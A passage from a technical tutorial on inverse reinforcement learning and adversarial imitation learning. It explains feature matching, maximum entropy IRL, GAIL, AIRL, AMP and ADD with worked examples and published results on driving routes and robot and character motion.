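The list $\mu(\pi)$ contains the policy's *feature expectations*, which are the discounted totals of each feature that it collects on average. For given weights, the return depends on the policy only through these totals. If a learner and a demonstrator spend the same amount of time in each lane and hit the same number of cars, they earn the same return, whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, their returns differ by at most $\varepsilon$, as long as the absolute values of the weights add up to 1 or less.

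The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a random policy and measure its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is smaller than $\varepsilon$, stop.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

At the end, a person tests the policies and picks one, or the program mixes them by choosing one at random before each attempt. Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop always stops after a limited number of rounds. But each round requires solving a complete reinforcement learning problem, so the method takes a lot of computation for anything larger than a simple simulation.

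The researchers tested the method on a simulated motorway with 15 features. One researcher drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous, and the learned policies imitated all five. The table shows the collision feature's average value for the demonstrator and the learner, along with the feature's weight in the reward that produced the learner's policy.

| Style | Demonstrator's collisions | Learner's collisions | Weight on collisions |
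|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars, prefer the right lane | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | 0.234 |
| Right lane, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Off the road, return to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | 0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | 0.009 |

The last two drivers had equally many collisions, so counting collisions would not distinguish them, but the method inferred very different weights for each. One driver deliberately hit cars, while the other just stayed in the middle lane, and the method put nearly all of that second driver's reward on the lane. Abbeel and Ng caution that their theory makes guarantees only about the behaviour, not the weights, though the weights generally made sense.

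The guarantee also depends on the features. If the demonstrator slows down near schools but no feature records whether a school is nearby, the learner can match every feature average and still speed past schools.

### Maximum entropy

Matching averages is ambiguous, because many weights can lead to the same policy and many mixtures of behaviour can have the same averages. This becomes a problem when the demonstrator is inconsistent, as people usually are, because then no single optimal policy matches the averages and the learner has to mix several. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) proposed considering every probability distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated averages and choosing the one with the highest *entropy*, which is the most even one.

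When actions have predictable results, the rule leads to a simple formula. Let $f(\zeta)$ be the feature totals along a path $\zeta$. The probability of the path is

$$P(\zeta)=\frac{e^{w\cdot f(\zeta)}}{Z(w)},\qquad Z(w)=\sum_{\zeta'}e^{w\cdot f(\zeta')}.$$

The exponent is the path's total reward, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Two paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path becomes exponentially less likely as its reward falls. The demonstrator can therefore make mistakes, but serious ones are rare. The Bradley-Terry model for comparisons has the same form, but it covers two attempts instead of all possible paths.

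To fit the weights, the program makes the demonstrated paths as probable as possible. The average log-probability of the demonstrations is $w\cdot\tilde f-\log Z(w)$, where $\tilde f$ is the demonstrated average of the features. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L(w)=\tilde f-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)f(\zeta),$$

the demonstrated averages minus the averages the model predicts. If the demonstrator crosses less rough ground than the model predicts, the weight on rough ground goes down. Once the averages match, the gradient is zero and the weights stop changing.

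### An example with three routes

Suppose a person regularly drives a small robot across a yard and has three routes to choose from. One takes 4 steps and crosses 2 rough cells. The others avoid the rough ground and take 6 and 8 steps. The person takes the 4-step route 20% of the time, the 6-step route 70% and the 8-step route 10%. The average is

$$0.2\times4+0.7\times6+0.1\times8=5.8$$

steps and $0.2\times2=0.4$ rough cells.

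With both weights at zero, the model gives each route a probability of one third, so it predicts 6 steps and 0.667 rough cells. The gradient is $5.8-6=-0.2$ for steps and $0.4-0.667=-0.267$ for rough cells. Adding the gradient to the weights gives the second row of this table, and repeating the process eventually gives the third.

| Weights (step, rough cell) | 4 steps, 2 rough | 6 steps | 8 steps | Predicted averages (steps, rough cells) |
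|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 6.00, 0.67 |
| −0.20, −0.27 | 34% | 39% | 26% | 5.84, 0.69 |
| −0.97, −1.60 | 20% | 70% | 10% | 5.80, 0.40 |

The first update nearly corrects the number of steps, but it slightly increases the predicted number of rough cells, because penalizing steps favors the short, rough route. Later updates fix this by lowering the weight on rough cells further.

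With so few routes, the final weights can also be calculated directly. The person takes the 6-step route seven times as often as the 8-step route, so two extra steps divide the probability by seven:

$$e^{2w_{\text{step}}}=\tfrac17\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_{\text{step}}=-\tfrac12\ln7\approx-0.97.$$

The rough route is two steps shorter than the 6-step route but only 2/7 as popular, so

$$e^{-2w_{\text{step}}+2w_{\text{rough}}}=\tfrac27\quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_{\text{rough}}\approx-1.60.$$

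Dividing one weight by the other shows that the person accepts about 1.6 extra steps to avoid one rough cell, and nobody had to state or guess that number.

The entropy rule didn't affect the result here, because only one set of probabilities matches the averages. If we add another route with 6 steps and no rough cells, the averages still imply that the two 6-step routes together account for 70% of trips, but any split between them would match the averages, even 70% and 0%. Maximum entropy gives each route 35%, because their features are the same.

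### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Because a city has far too many routes to list, Ziebart and colleagues worked backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the paths from each junction to the destination. These sums give the probability of each turn. A forward pass from the starting point then gives the expected number of visits to each road, which is enough to compute the gradient.

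Their data came from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had over 300,000 segments. The researchers described routes by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and tested the models on the other 7,403.

| Model | Average share of the real route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
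|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Widest margin | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Probability for each turn separately | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

The widest-margin method, which is related to Abbeel and Ng's, looks for a reward that makes the demonstrated routes clearly better than all others. Such a reward may not exist if drivers are inconsistent. The third model bases the probability of each turn on the best route that follows it, so it can favor one route over others that are equally good. If three equally good routes lead to the same place and two of them share the first turn, the model gives those two 25% each and the other 50%. Ziebart and colleagues' model gives each route a probability of one third.

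The improvement over the fastest route is moderate, about ten percentage points on the stricter measure. Even the best model was noticeably wrong on almost half the trips, though it used only 22 features and had no information about things like a favourite street or a badly timed traffic light.

The formula needs a correction when actions have uncertain results. Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes chance has little effect on what people choose. A later version, *maximum causal entropy*, bases each choice only on what the demonstrator could have known at the time. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes it as the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning.

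### What behaviour can't reveal

Maximum entropy always gives an answer, but other rewards may fit the demonstrations equally well. One source of this ambiguity is potential-based shaping, which goes back to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell and adds the change in a potential to each reward. The online study notes *Inverse RL* discuss it because it produces many rewards with the same best policy.

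In the yard, let the potential be 3 at the start and 0 at the destination, with any values in between. The additions sum to −3 on every route, so the probabilities of the routes don't change. No number of trips between these two points could show whether the person's true reward included the additions. This ambiguity does no harm if the reward is only used to train an agent, but it can mislead someone who reads the numbers to find out which parts of the yard the person likes.

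Shaping can also make a learned reward fail when the environment changes. Suppose a robot watches someone use a lift in which the left button leads to the kitchen and the right button to the cellar. The person always presses left. A reward for reaching the kitchen explains this, and so does a reward for pressing the left button. If an electrician swaps the wires, an agent with the first reward learns to press right, while an agent with the second still presses left and ends up in the cellar. Making the learned reward depend only on the state, not the action, rules out the second explanation.

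Other features may never have varied. If all three routes in the yard cross one puddle, the demonstrated and predicted averages for puddles are equal from the beginning. The gradient is zero, and the weight stays at its initial value, usually zero. An engineer could easily take a zero weight to mean the person doesn't mind puddles.

Mistakes are harder to deal with. The figure of 1.6 steps in the route example is based on the assumption that the person errs in the way the formula describes. Suppose instead that the person means to take the 6-step route on 80% of trips, but on one in eight of those trips misses the turn and ends up on the rough route. The recordings would be the same as before, with observed shares of 20%, 70% and 10%, but the intended shares are 10%, 80% and 10%. Fitting the weights to the intended shares gives −1.04 per step and −2.08 per rough cell, so the person would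 accept 2 extra steps to avoid a rough cell, not 1.6.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Behaviour depends on both what a person wants and how they act on it, but an observer sees only the behaviour. A person who pursues a reward perfectly behaves exactly like one who wants the opposite and gets every decision wrong. More observations don't help, because both explanations predict the same behaviour in every situation. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any other. An engineer has to add an assumption about how people make mistakes. For a taxi driver, it is probably good enough to assume that worse routes are rarer. That assumption is poor for a beginner who always makes the same mistake, because the model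 would treat the mistake as a preference.

### What narrows the possibilities

Demonstrations in new environments help determine the weights of the features. Suppose a driver always chooses the best route, and in the yard that is the 6-step route rather than the 4-step route across two rough cells. If $a$ is the penalty for a step and $b$ the added penalty for a rough cell, then $6a\le4a+2b$, or $b\ge a$. A rough cell could be as bad as one step or as bad as a hundred. In a second yard, the driver crosses a rough cell to avoid a detour of 3 extra steps, so $b\le3a$. In a third, the driver takes a detour of 2 extra steps to avoid a rough cell, so $b\ge2a$. A rough cell is therefore as bad as 2 to 3 steps. More trips in the first yard would not have narrowed the range, because the driver always takes the same route there.

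*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that works for a person on a series of tasks. Whenever the agent surprises the person by acting differently from how they would have, the person demonstrates what it should have done. The aim is to keep the number of surprises low. This focuses the person's effort on cases where the agent's current reward is wrong, much as DAgger collects corrections where the policy goes wrong.

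Even so, the all-zero reward ($a=b=0$) satisfies the inequalities from all three yards and would satisfy those from any other. Only an assumption, such as Ng and Russell's margin or the maximum-entropy formula, can exclude it. The engineer also can't use new environments to separate preferences from mistakes without already having some idea of what the mistakes look like.

### Learning the features too

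All these methods require a person to choose the features, which can take considerable expertise. In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) mention earlier work on table tennis that used the distance from the ball to the opponent's elbow as a feature. They replaced the weighted sum of features with a neural network that outputs a cost $c(\zeta)$ for a path $\zeta$, and modeled the path's probability as proportional to $e^{-c(\zeta)}$.

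A robot arm can move in infinitely many ways, and nobody can calculate the sum $Z$ over all of them. Finn and colleagues estimated it from a sample of movements that the robot had actually tried. The network minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}c(\zeta_i)+\log\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-c(\zeta_j)}}{q(\zeta_j)},$$

where the first sum covers the $N$ demonstrations and the second covers $M$ sampled movements. The first part lowers the cost of what the person did, and the second raises the cost of what the robot tried. Dividing by $q(\zeta_j)$, the probability with which the robot's policy produced that movement, keeps frequent movements from counting too much.

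The estimate is poor if all the sampled movements have a high cost, because low-cost movements contribute the largest terms to $Z$. The robot therefore keeps improving its policy on the current cost and adds the new movements to the sample. If the cost network wrongly assigns a low cost to some odd movement, the robot soon produces examples of it, and training on them raises its cost. Unlike Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, this method doesn't have to solve a complete reinforcement learning problem before each change to the reward. Discriminator-based methods alternate between updating a policy and updating a reward in much the same way.

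Finn and colleagues taught a real PR2 robot to place a plate gently in a dish rack and to pour almonds from one cup into another, guiding its arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each task. They also tried writing a cost for the plate task by hand, but the robot then moved so forcefully that it cracked a plate. The table compares their method with an earlier one that doesn't improve its samples. "Reused cost" means that the robot learned the cost once, kept it fixed, and used it to train a new policy for a new target position.

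| Task and cost | Earlier method | Guided cost learning | Reused cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, simpler cost without a network | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

The network was necessary for pouring, and the learning took only about 75 to 130 practice movements. But the reused cost mostly failed when the cup moved, which is a serious weakness because the main argument for inferring a reward is that it still applies when the situation changes. The policy did well only if the robot continued learning the cost in the new position. Finn and colleagues conclude that for complex skills the learned cost tends to explain the demonstrations only locally, and say that one can keep the policy and discard the cost.

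Some of the design was still done by hand. A flexible network can fit 30 demonstrations in many ways, so the researchers added two penalties to narrow the choice. One discourages sudden changes in cost, and the other encourages the cost to fall steadily during a demonstration. The second suits tasks that move towards a goal but would be wrong for stirring a pot. The researchers also fixed the weight of a penalty for motor effort. The network's inputs included the gripper's position and speed relative to the target, so a person had already decided what mattered for the plate task. For pouring, the robot had to find the cup using visual features that another network had learned. An attempt to learn the cost directly from pixels failed because too many cost functions fitted the demonstrations.

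### Rewards for places nobody demonstrated

*BC-IRL* (2023) addresses the problem of local rewards by changing the criterion for a good reward. Maximum-entropy methods raise the reward on demonstrated states and lower it on other states the agent visits. The resulting reward can be high along the demonstrated paths and equally low everywhere else, so an agent that starts somewhere new has no indication of which way to go.

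BC-IRL instead judges a reward by the policy it produces. The program repeats three steps:

1. Update the policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward.
2. Measure how far the updated policy's actions are from the demonstrated ones.
3. Calculate how a small change in each of the reward's parameters would have altered that update, and change them so that the next policy acts more like the demonstrator.

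The third step works only if the program can trace the reward's effect through the learning algorithm, which rules out some popular algorithms. The method also needs demonstrations that record the actions taken, so video alone isn't enough.

In a simple test, a point had to move to the centre of a square, and four demonstrations showed it approaching from different directions. The maximum-entropy methods learned an X-shaped reward that followed the demonstrated paths. BC-IRL learned a reward that increased towards the centre from every part of the square.

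The researchers then used a simulated robot arm that had to reach a given point. The 100 demonstrations covered goals within a 20-centimetre cube, and the hardest test used a 55-centimetre cube. They compared BC-IRL with AIRL, a discriminator-based method. Plain behavioural cloning succeeded 35% of the time in this test.

| What they carried over to the hardest test | BC-IRL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
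| The reward, with a new policy trained on it | 76% | 34% |
| The policy, without more training | 48% | 38% |

With BC-IRL, the reward carried over much better than the policy, which is consistent with Ng and Russell's argument for inferring rewards. With AIRL, the reward did slightly worse than the policy. Whether a learned reward transfers better than a policy therefore depends on how the program learned the reward. The comparison also gave the reward an advantage, because the new policy could practise in the new conditions and the old one couldn't.

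BC-IRL's advantage was less clear when the researchers put an obstacle in the moving point's way. From new starting positions, it ended 0.79 from the goal on average, against 0.83 for an exact maximum-entropy method, and its results varied a lot between runs. The researchers also tested two hand-written rewards on this task. A reward only for reaching the goal failed, but a one-line reward for each reduction in distance to the goal did better than the learned reward. Inferring a reward makes little sense for a task like this, where an engineer can easily define progress.

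### Routes in Google Maps

Drivers' preferences are much harder to write down because they depend on traffic, hills, road surfaces and how safe a street feels. But millions of people demonstrate these preferences every day. Google's researchers applied inverse reinforcement learning to 110 million recorded trips on a road network with 200 million states, in what was then the largest published study of the method.

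A learned reward suits this problem better than a learned policy. A policy would have to take the destination into account and make a decision at every junction for every request. With a reward, Google can calculate the value for each road segment once, store it, and have an ordinary route-finding program use the same values to find a route to any destination.

The researchers also changed the model of how people choose routes. Maximum entropy assumes that drivers weigh all possible paths to the destination, while a simpler model considers only the best path after each turn. Their method considers all paths for a certain number of steps and only the best one after that. Ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy. They suggest that people may plan similarly, considering the next few turns carefully and the rest roughly.

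The existing system added hand-tuned penalties to the predicted travel time, such as penalties for U-turns and unpaved roads. The table shows how often each version's route matched the driver's exactly in nine test cities. The learned rewards all use the ten-step method.

| Reward | Driving | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time only | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
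| Learned weighted sum | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Learned neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| Neural network plus a separate value for each road segment | 50.3% | 55.6% |

In the final worldwide model for driving, exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. The paper reports this as a 15.9% relative improvement, and the corresponding improvement for two-wheelers in the test cities is 24.1%. An exact match is a strict standard, since a route that differs by one side street counts as wrong.

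Most of the improvement came from a more expressive reward. With the richest reward, the new ten-step method was only about 0.4% more accurate for driving than the best older algorithm, maximum entropy. The separate values for road segments added several percentage points. These values account for nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters, and they can correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the data listed a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed, and the model learned from drivers' behaviour to use the road.

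These values are the opposite of the succinct, transferable reward that Ng and Russell had in mind. A correction for one road in Nottingham gives no information about a new road elsewhere, so this part of the model depends on Google having recordings from almost everywhere. Even the general preferences are partly local. The researchers trained a separate model for each region, and the models did worse when tested outside their own regions.

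Training started from the hand-tuned penalties, and the learned reward adjusted them. The researchers filtered out trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual length, but they acknowledge that bad routes remain and that the model learns some preferences that drivers don't have. The data may also be distorted because all the trips came from people navigating with Google Maps. Many of these drivers were probably following routes that the older system had suggested, in which case the recordings partly reflect Google's earlier penalties as well as the drivers' own preferences.

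## Learning a reward by telling demonstrated motion from the agent's own

Inferring a reward and then training a policy on it is slow, and many engineers only want the policy. *Adversarial imitation* trains the reward and the policy together. A network called the discriminator learns to tell demonstrated behaviour from the agent's own, and the agent earns more reward when its behaviour looks like the demonstrations. The method is called adversarial because the policy learns to make the discriminator's task harder.

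### The training loop

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the best-known version, GAIL. They adapted it from generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images in a similar way. The program repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records the states and actions.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of demonstrated and recorded steps. For each one it outputs a number $D$ between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the step came from the demonstrations.
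3. The program turns $D$ into a reward for each of the agent's steps.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy, which then produces new behaviour for step 1.

The full objective is

$$\min_\pi\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]-\lambda H(\pi),$$

where $\pi_E$ is the demonstrator's policy, $\pi$ is the agent's, and $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the agent's actions, which $\lambda$ weights. The first two terms are the usual training objective for a classifier. The discriminator makes them as large as possible and the policy makes them as small as possible. A common choice of reward for the policy is

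$$r=-\log\big(1-D(s,a)\big).$$

Suppose a demonstrator picks up a cup by the handle 90% of the time and by the rim 10%, while the agent currently uses the handle 30% of the time. If the discriminator is trained on equal numbers of grips from each, its best estimate of the probability that a handle grip came from the demonstrator is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. The table shows how the rewards change as the agent's mix of grips changes.

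| Agent's handle grips | *D* for handle | *D* for rim | Reward for handle | Reward for rim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.13 | 1.39 | 0.13 |
| 95% | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At first the handle earns far more reward, so the agent grips it more often. If handle grips overshoot to 95%, the rim earns more, and their share falls again. The process settles when the agent's behaviour has the same distribution as the demonstrator's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) gives the general result that, apart from the entropy term, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical.

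These distributions are *occupancy measures*, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps counting for less. They include the consequences of earlier actions. A robot arm that drifts away from the cup reaches states that the demonstrations don't contain, and it loses reward there until it learns to avoid drifting, a correction that behavioural cloning lacks.

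Ho and Ermon proved that inferring a reward by maximum entropy and then training on it also amounts to matching occupancy measures. The method's penalty on complicated rewards determines how it measures the mismatch. With no penalty, the match must be exact. This is useless in practice because a few recordings leave out nearly every state, and the agent would have to avoid every state they omit. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features gives Abbeel and Ng's feature matching, which works only as well as the features. The discriminator allows a flexible reward without requiring an exact match.

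### Why the finished discriminator isn't a reward

In the last row of the table, both grips earn 0.69. Fu, Luo and Levine point out in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) that GAIL's discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action once training has fully converged. An agent trained from scratch on that output would learn nothing, because every policy would earn the same. For this reason the survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) doesn't fully count GAIL as inverse reinforcement learning.

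Saving the discriminator earlier doesn't solve the problem. The rewards in the first row would push a new agent to use the handle every time, because they were correcting an agent that used it too rarely.

Fu and colleagues' method, AIRL, changes the form of the discriminator so that it contains a reward:

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the agent's policy gives to the action. The program already has that probability, so the network only has to learn $f$. At convergence $D$ is still 0.5, but only if $e^f$ equals the action's probability. In the cup example, $f$ is log 0.9 = −0.11 for the handle and log 0.1 = −2.30 for the rim, so it is still higher for the grip the demonstrator prefers.

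By itself, this $f$ mostly encourages the agent to copy the demonstrator's actions. In the lift example, it would still reward pressing the left button after the electrician had swapped the wires. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into two parts:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s)$$

The second part has the form of potential-based shaping and can account for how promising each state is, which leaves $g$ to represent the reward itself. Because $g$ depends only on the state, it can reward being in the kitchen but not pressing a button. The researchers proved that $g$ recovers the true reward, up to an added constant, if the true reward also depends only on the state, actions have predictable results, and the environment meets a technical condition on how its states connect.

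The first of these conditions rules out many robot tasks because they penalize motor effort, which depends on the action. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same restriction. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, AIRL did about as well as GAIL in the original environment and far better when the environment changed. But in the later *BC-IRL* robot-arm test, AIRL's reward transferred to new conditions slightly less well than its policy did.

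### Matching a style

For simulated characters, the trained policy is usually what people want, so it matters less that the reward can't be reused. A discriminator is attractive mainly because nobody has to choose which recorded frame the character should match. *DeepMimic*'s tracking reward needs such a frame at every moment. Choosing it is easy with one clip, but a character that must walk to a target and punch it needs something to decide when to switch from a walking clip to a punching clip.

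Peng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *AMP*, removed this choice. AMP, short for adversarial motion priors, compares the character with a whole collection of clips. The clips contain no actions, so the discriminator looks at pairs of successive states instead of states and actions. It trains towards an output of 1 for pairs from the clips and −1 for pairs from the character. The *style reward* is

$$r^S=\max\big[0,\ 1-0.25\,(D(s,s')-1)^2\big],$$

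which is 1 when $D$ is 1, 0.75 when $D$ is 0, and 0 when $D$ is −1. A hand-written task reward $r^G$, such as one for moving at a given speed, specifies what the character should achieve:

$$r=w^Gr^G+w^Sr^S$$

Peng and colleagues set both weights to 0.5 for all their tasks. Their largest collection contained 56 clips of walking, jogging and running, a little over seven minutes in total. A character trained with it walked when the target speed was low and ran when it was high, and scored 0.90 out of 1 for following the commanded speed and direction. A character trained with only running clips scored 0.63, and one trained with only walking clips scored 0.46, so the range of gaits came from the data and not just from the task reward. The character that had to punch a target learned to walk up to it first, although no clip showed both walking and punching.

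This flexibility makes imitation somewhat less accurate. Peng and colleagues also trained AMP characters to imitate single clips and compared them with characters trained on a tracking reward. Because an AMP character moves at its own pace, they aligned the timing before measuring the error. The tracking reward still gave the smaller error on 18 of 20 motions. On the front flip, AMP's character shuffled forwards without flipping. Shuffling let it avoid falling, and most moments of a shuffle presumably look more like the clip than a failed flip does.

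### A robot dog

Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, tested whether AMP could replace a complicated hand-written reward on a real four-legged robot. Their task reward covered only the commanded speed and turning rate. An existing hand-written reward added 13 terms for style and safety, including penalties for large motor torques, collisions, sudden changes of action and hard footfalls. They replaced all 13 with a discriminator trained on 4.5 seconds of motion from a German Shepherd, after fitting the dog's movements to the robot's body.

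The table shows the speed each simulated robot reached and its *cost of transport*, which is its mechanical power divided by the product of its weight and speed. A lower cost of transport is better.

| Commanded speed | Learned style reward | 13 written terms | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 m/s | 0.36 m/s, cost 1.07 | 0.41 m/s, cost 1.54 | 0.42 m/s, cost 14.03 |
| 0.8 m/s | 0.77 m/s, cost 0.93 | 0.88 m/s, cost 1.37 | 0.82 m/s, cost 8.00 |
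| 1.2 m/s | 1.11 m/s, cost 1.02 | 1.28 m/s, cost 1.40 | 1.22 m/s, cost 6.05 |
| 1.6 m/s | 1.52 m/s, cost 1.12 | 1.67 m/s, cost 1.41 | 1.61 m/s, cost 5.18 |

The robot followed commands most accurately when trained with the task reward alone, but it did so by vibrating its feet violently against the ground. Escontrela and colleagues considered this too dangerous to try on the real robot. With the learned style reward, the robot matched the commanded speed about as closely as it did with the hand-written terms, and it used 21% to 32% less energy for the distance covered. The real robot changed its gait from a pace to a canter when the commanded speed rose from 1 to 2 metres a second.

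The researchers attribute the saving to the dog's gait, which evolution has made efficient. The result therefore depends on having an animal of roughly the right shape to record. The researchers also compared AMP with only one hand-written reward, and a stronger penalty for effort might have narrowed the gap.

### Learning how to combine the errors

Some animation work needs an exact copy of a clip. For this purpose Zhang and colleagues developed ADD, the adversarial differential discriminator. It keeps *DeepMimic*'s frame-by-frame comparison but replaces the fixed weights and scales with a discriminator. At each step the program subtracts the character's features from those of the matching frame, which gives a list of errors:

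$$\Delta_t=\phi(\hat s_t)\ominus\phi(s_t)$$

Here $\hat s_t$ is the recorded state, $s_t$ is the character's state, and $\phi$ extracts features such as joint rotations and speeds. The discriminator learns to distinguish these lists from the list a perfect copy would produce, which contains only zeros. That zero vector is its only positive example. Its objective is

$$\max_D\ \log D(0)+\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\log(1-D(\Delta))\big]-\lambda_{GP}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\lVert\nabla_\Delta D(\Delta)\rVert^2\big],$$

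and the character's reward is $-\log(1-D(\Delta_t))$.

The last term of the objective is the *gradient penalty*, which discourages steep changes in $D$. Without it, the discriminator could separate the examples perfectly by outputting 1 for the zero vector and 0 for everything else. A hand 2 centimetres out of place would then get the same reward as one 50 centimetres out of place, so the reward wouldn't reflect the character's improvement. With the penalty, $D$ has to fall gradually as the errors grow. When Zhang and colleagues removed it, tracking errors were much higher and many policies failed to learn the motion. Penalising steepness only at the zero vector, the counterpart of AMP's penalty on its clips, worked less well than penalising it at the character's actual errors.

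The slope of $D$ with respect to each error acts as that error's weight. It changes during training, whereas a written reward would keep the same weights throughout. To show this, Zhang and colleagues used ADD to fit a curve that oscillates faster the further it is from the origin. As the network learned the easy part near the origin, the discriminator shifted weight to the harder points further out.

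Those fixed weights can make a large difference. Zhang and colleagues tried six sets of weights and scales for the *DeepMimic* reward on a collection of about 90 minutes of motion. Three similar sets worked well, but one led to slow learning, one to jittery movement, and one to poor results on every measure. ADD tracked the motion better than any of the six.

### The MimicKit comparison

Peng's *MimicKit* paper compares the written reward, AMP and ADD on 11 single clips. For each method and clip, it gives the average position error in metres over five training runs with different random seeds, each tested on 4,096 episodes. The number after ± is the spread between runs.

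| Motion | Written reward (*DeepMimic*) | AMP | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartwheel | 0.144 ± 0.153 | 0.076 ± 0.006 | **0.017 ± 0.000** |
| Backflip | 0.111 ± 0.054 | 0.267 ± 0.015 | **0.062 ± 0.001** |
| Spinning kick | 0.078 ± 0.062 | 0.064 ± 0.010 | **0.025 ± 0.000** |
| Walk | **0.009 ± 0.001** | 0.132 ± 0.021 | **0.009 ± 0.001** |
| Sideflip | **0.138 ± 0.004** | 0.387 ± 0.011 | 0.145 ± 0.006 |
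| Roll | **0.115 ± 0.132** | 0.141 ± 0.031 | 0.152 ± 0.005 |
| Run | **0.013 ± 0.002** | 0.163 ± 0.008 | 0.165 ± 0.017 |

Over all 11 motions, ADD had a lower error than the written reward on five, a higher error on five and the same error on one. Its clearest advantage is that its results are more consistent from run to run. For the cartwheel, the spread of the written reward's errors is larger than their average, which means some runs went well and others failed. For example, three runs with an error of 0.02 and two with 0.33 would produce almost exactly the figures in the table.

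ADD's failures were consistent too. Its character stayed standing instead of doing the sideflip, and lay down and got up again instead of rolling. Its error on the run was more than 12 times that of the hand-written reward, even though it matched joint speeds more closely. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the problem is the position of the pelvis, which accounts for only three numbers in a long list of errors. The gradient penalty keeps the discriminator from giving those three numbers much more weight than the rest. An engineer writing the reward by hand can raise the weight on position.

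The comparison also left out the rule that normally ends an attempt when the character's pose strays too far from the recording, because AMP has no matching frame to measure that distance from. Restoring the rule generally improves accuracy and consistency, and *MimicKit* uses it by default for both tracking methods. The rule helps prevent failures like the written reward's cartwheels, so the gap of 0.144 to 0.017 probably overstates ADD's advantage in normal use. It might also have prevented ADD's failures on the sideflip and roll.

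The ADD paper reports the same figures for these motions, so the two papers describe a single experiment. Peng also helped develop all three methods. The ADD paper adds two parkour clips, including one in which the character has to vault over boxes. With the written reward, the character tripped and then ran in place, with an error of 0.223, while with ADD it cleared the boxes, with an error of 0.030.

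### What people still set by hand

A discriminator's output depends only on the features it receives, which people choose. Peng and colleagues gave AMP's discriminator the speed and turning rate of the pelvis, the rotation and speed of each joint, and the positions of the hands and feet. When they left out the joint speeds, a character that was supposed to roll sometimes held a fixed pose on the ground instead. A network can in principle compute the joint speeds from two successive poses, but in practice this wasn't enough.

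Zhang and colleagues set the strength of the gradient penalty to 1 for most of ADD's motion clips, 0.1 for a climbing clip and for a four-legged robot, and 0.001 for a simple two-legged walker.

The designer also still has to balance style against task. Escontrela and colleagues gave style a weight of 0.65 and the task 0.35, whereas AMP originally gave each 0.5. ADD can put the task errors in the same list as the motion errors, so that the discriminator weighs them together. But when Zhang and colleagues did this for a character that had to follow steering commands, they still set a weight by hand, multiplying the steering errors by 50.

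These are still fewer settings than a hand-written tracking reward needs. The one in Zhang and colleagues' experiments had five weights, five scales and a separate weight for each joint. The researchers had to retune it when they switched from the simulated humanoid to a Sony robot with different proportions, while ADD's penalty strength stayed at 1. For the four-legged robot, ADD combined 12 objectives in place of a carefully tuned reward. With ADD, the robot lifted its feet higher and kept its body steadier, but followed forward-speed commands slightly less well.

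### When the discriminator gets too good

Adversarial training is often unstable because each network's task changes whenever the other improves. Peng and colleagues found the gradient penalty to be the most important part of AMP's design. Without it, performance fluctuated widely during training.

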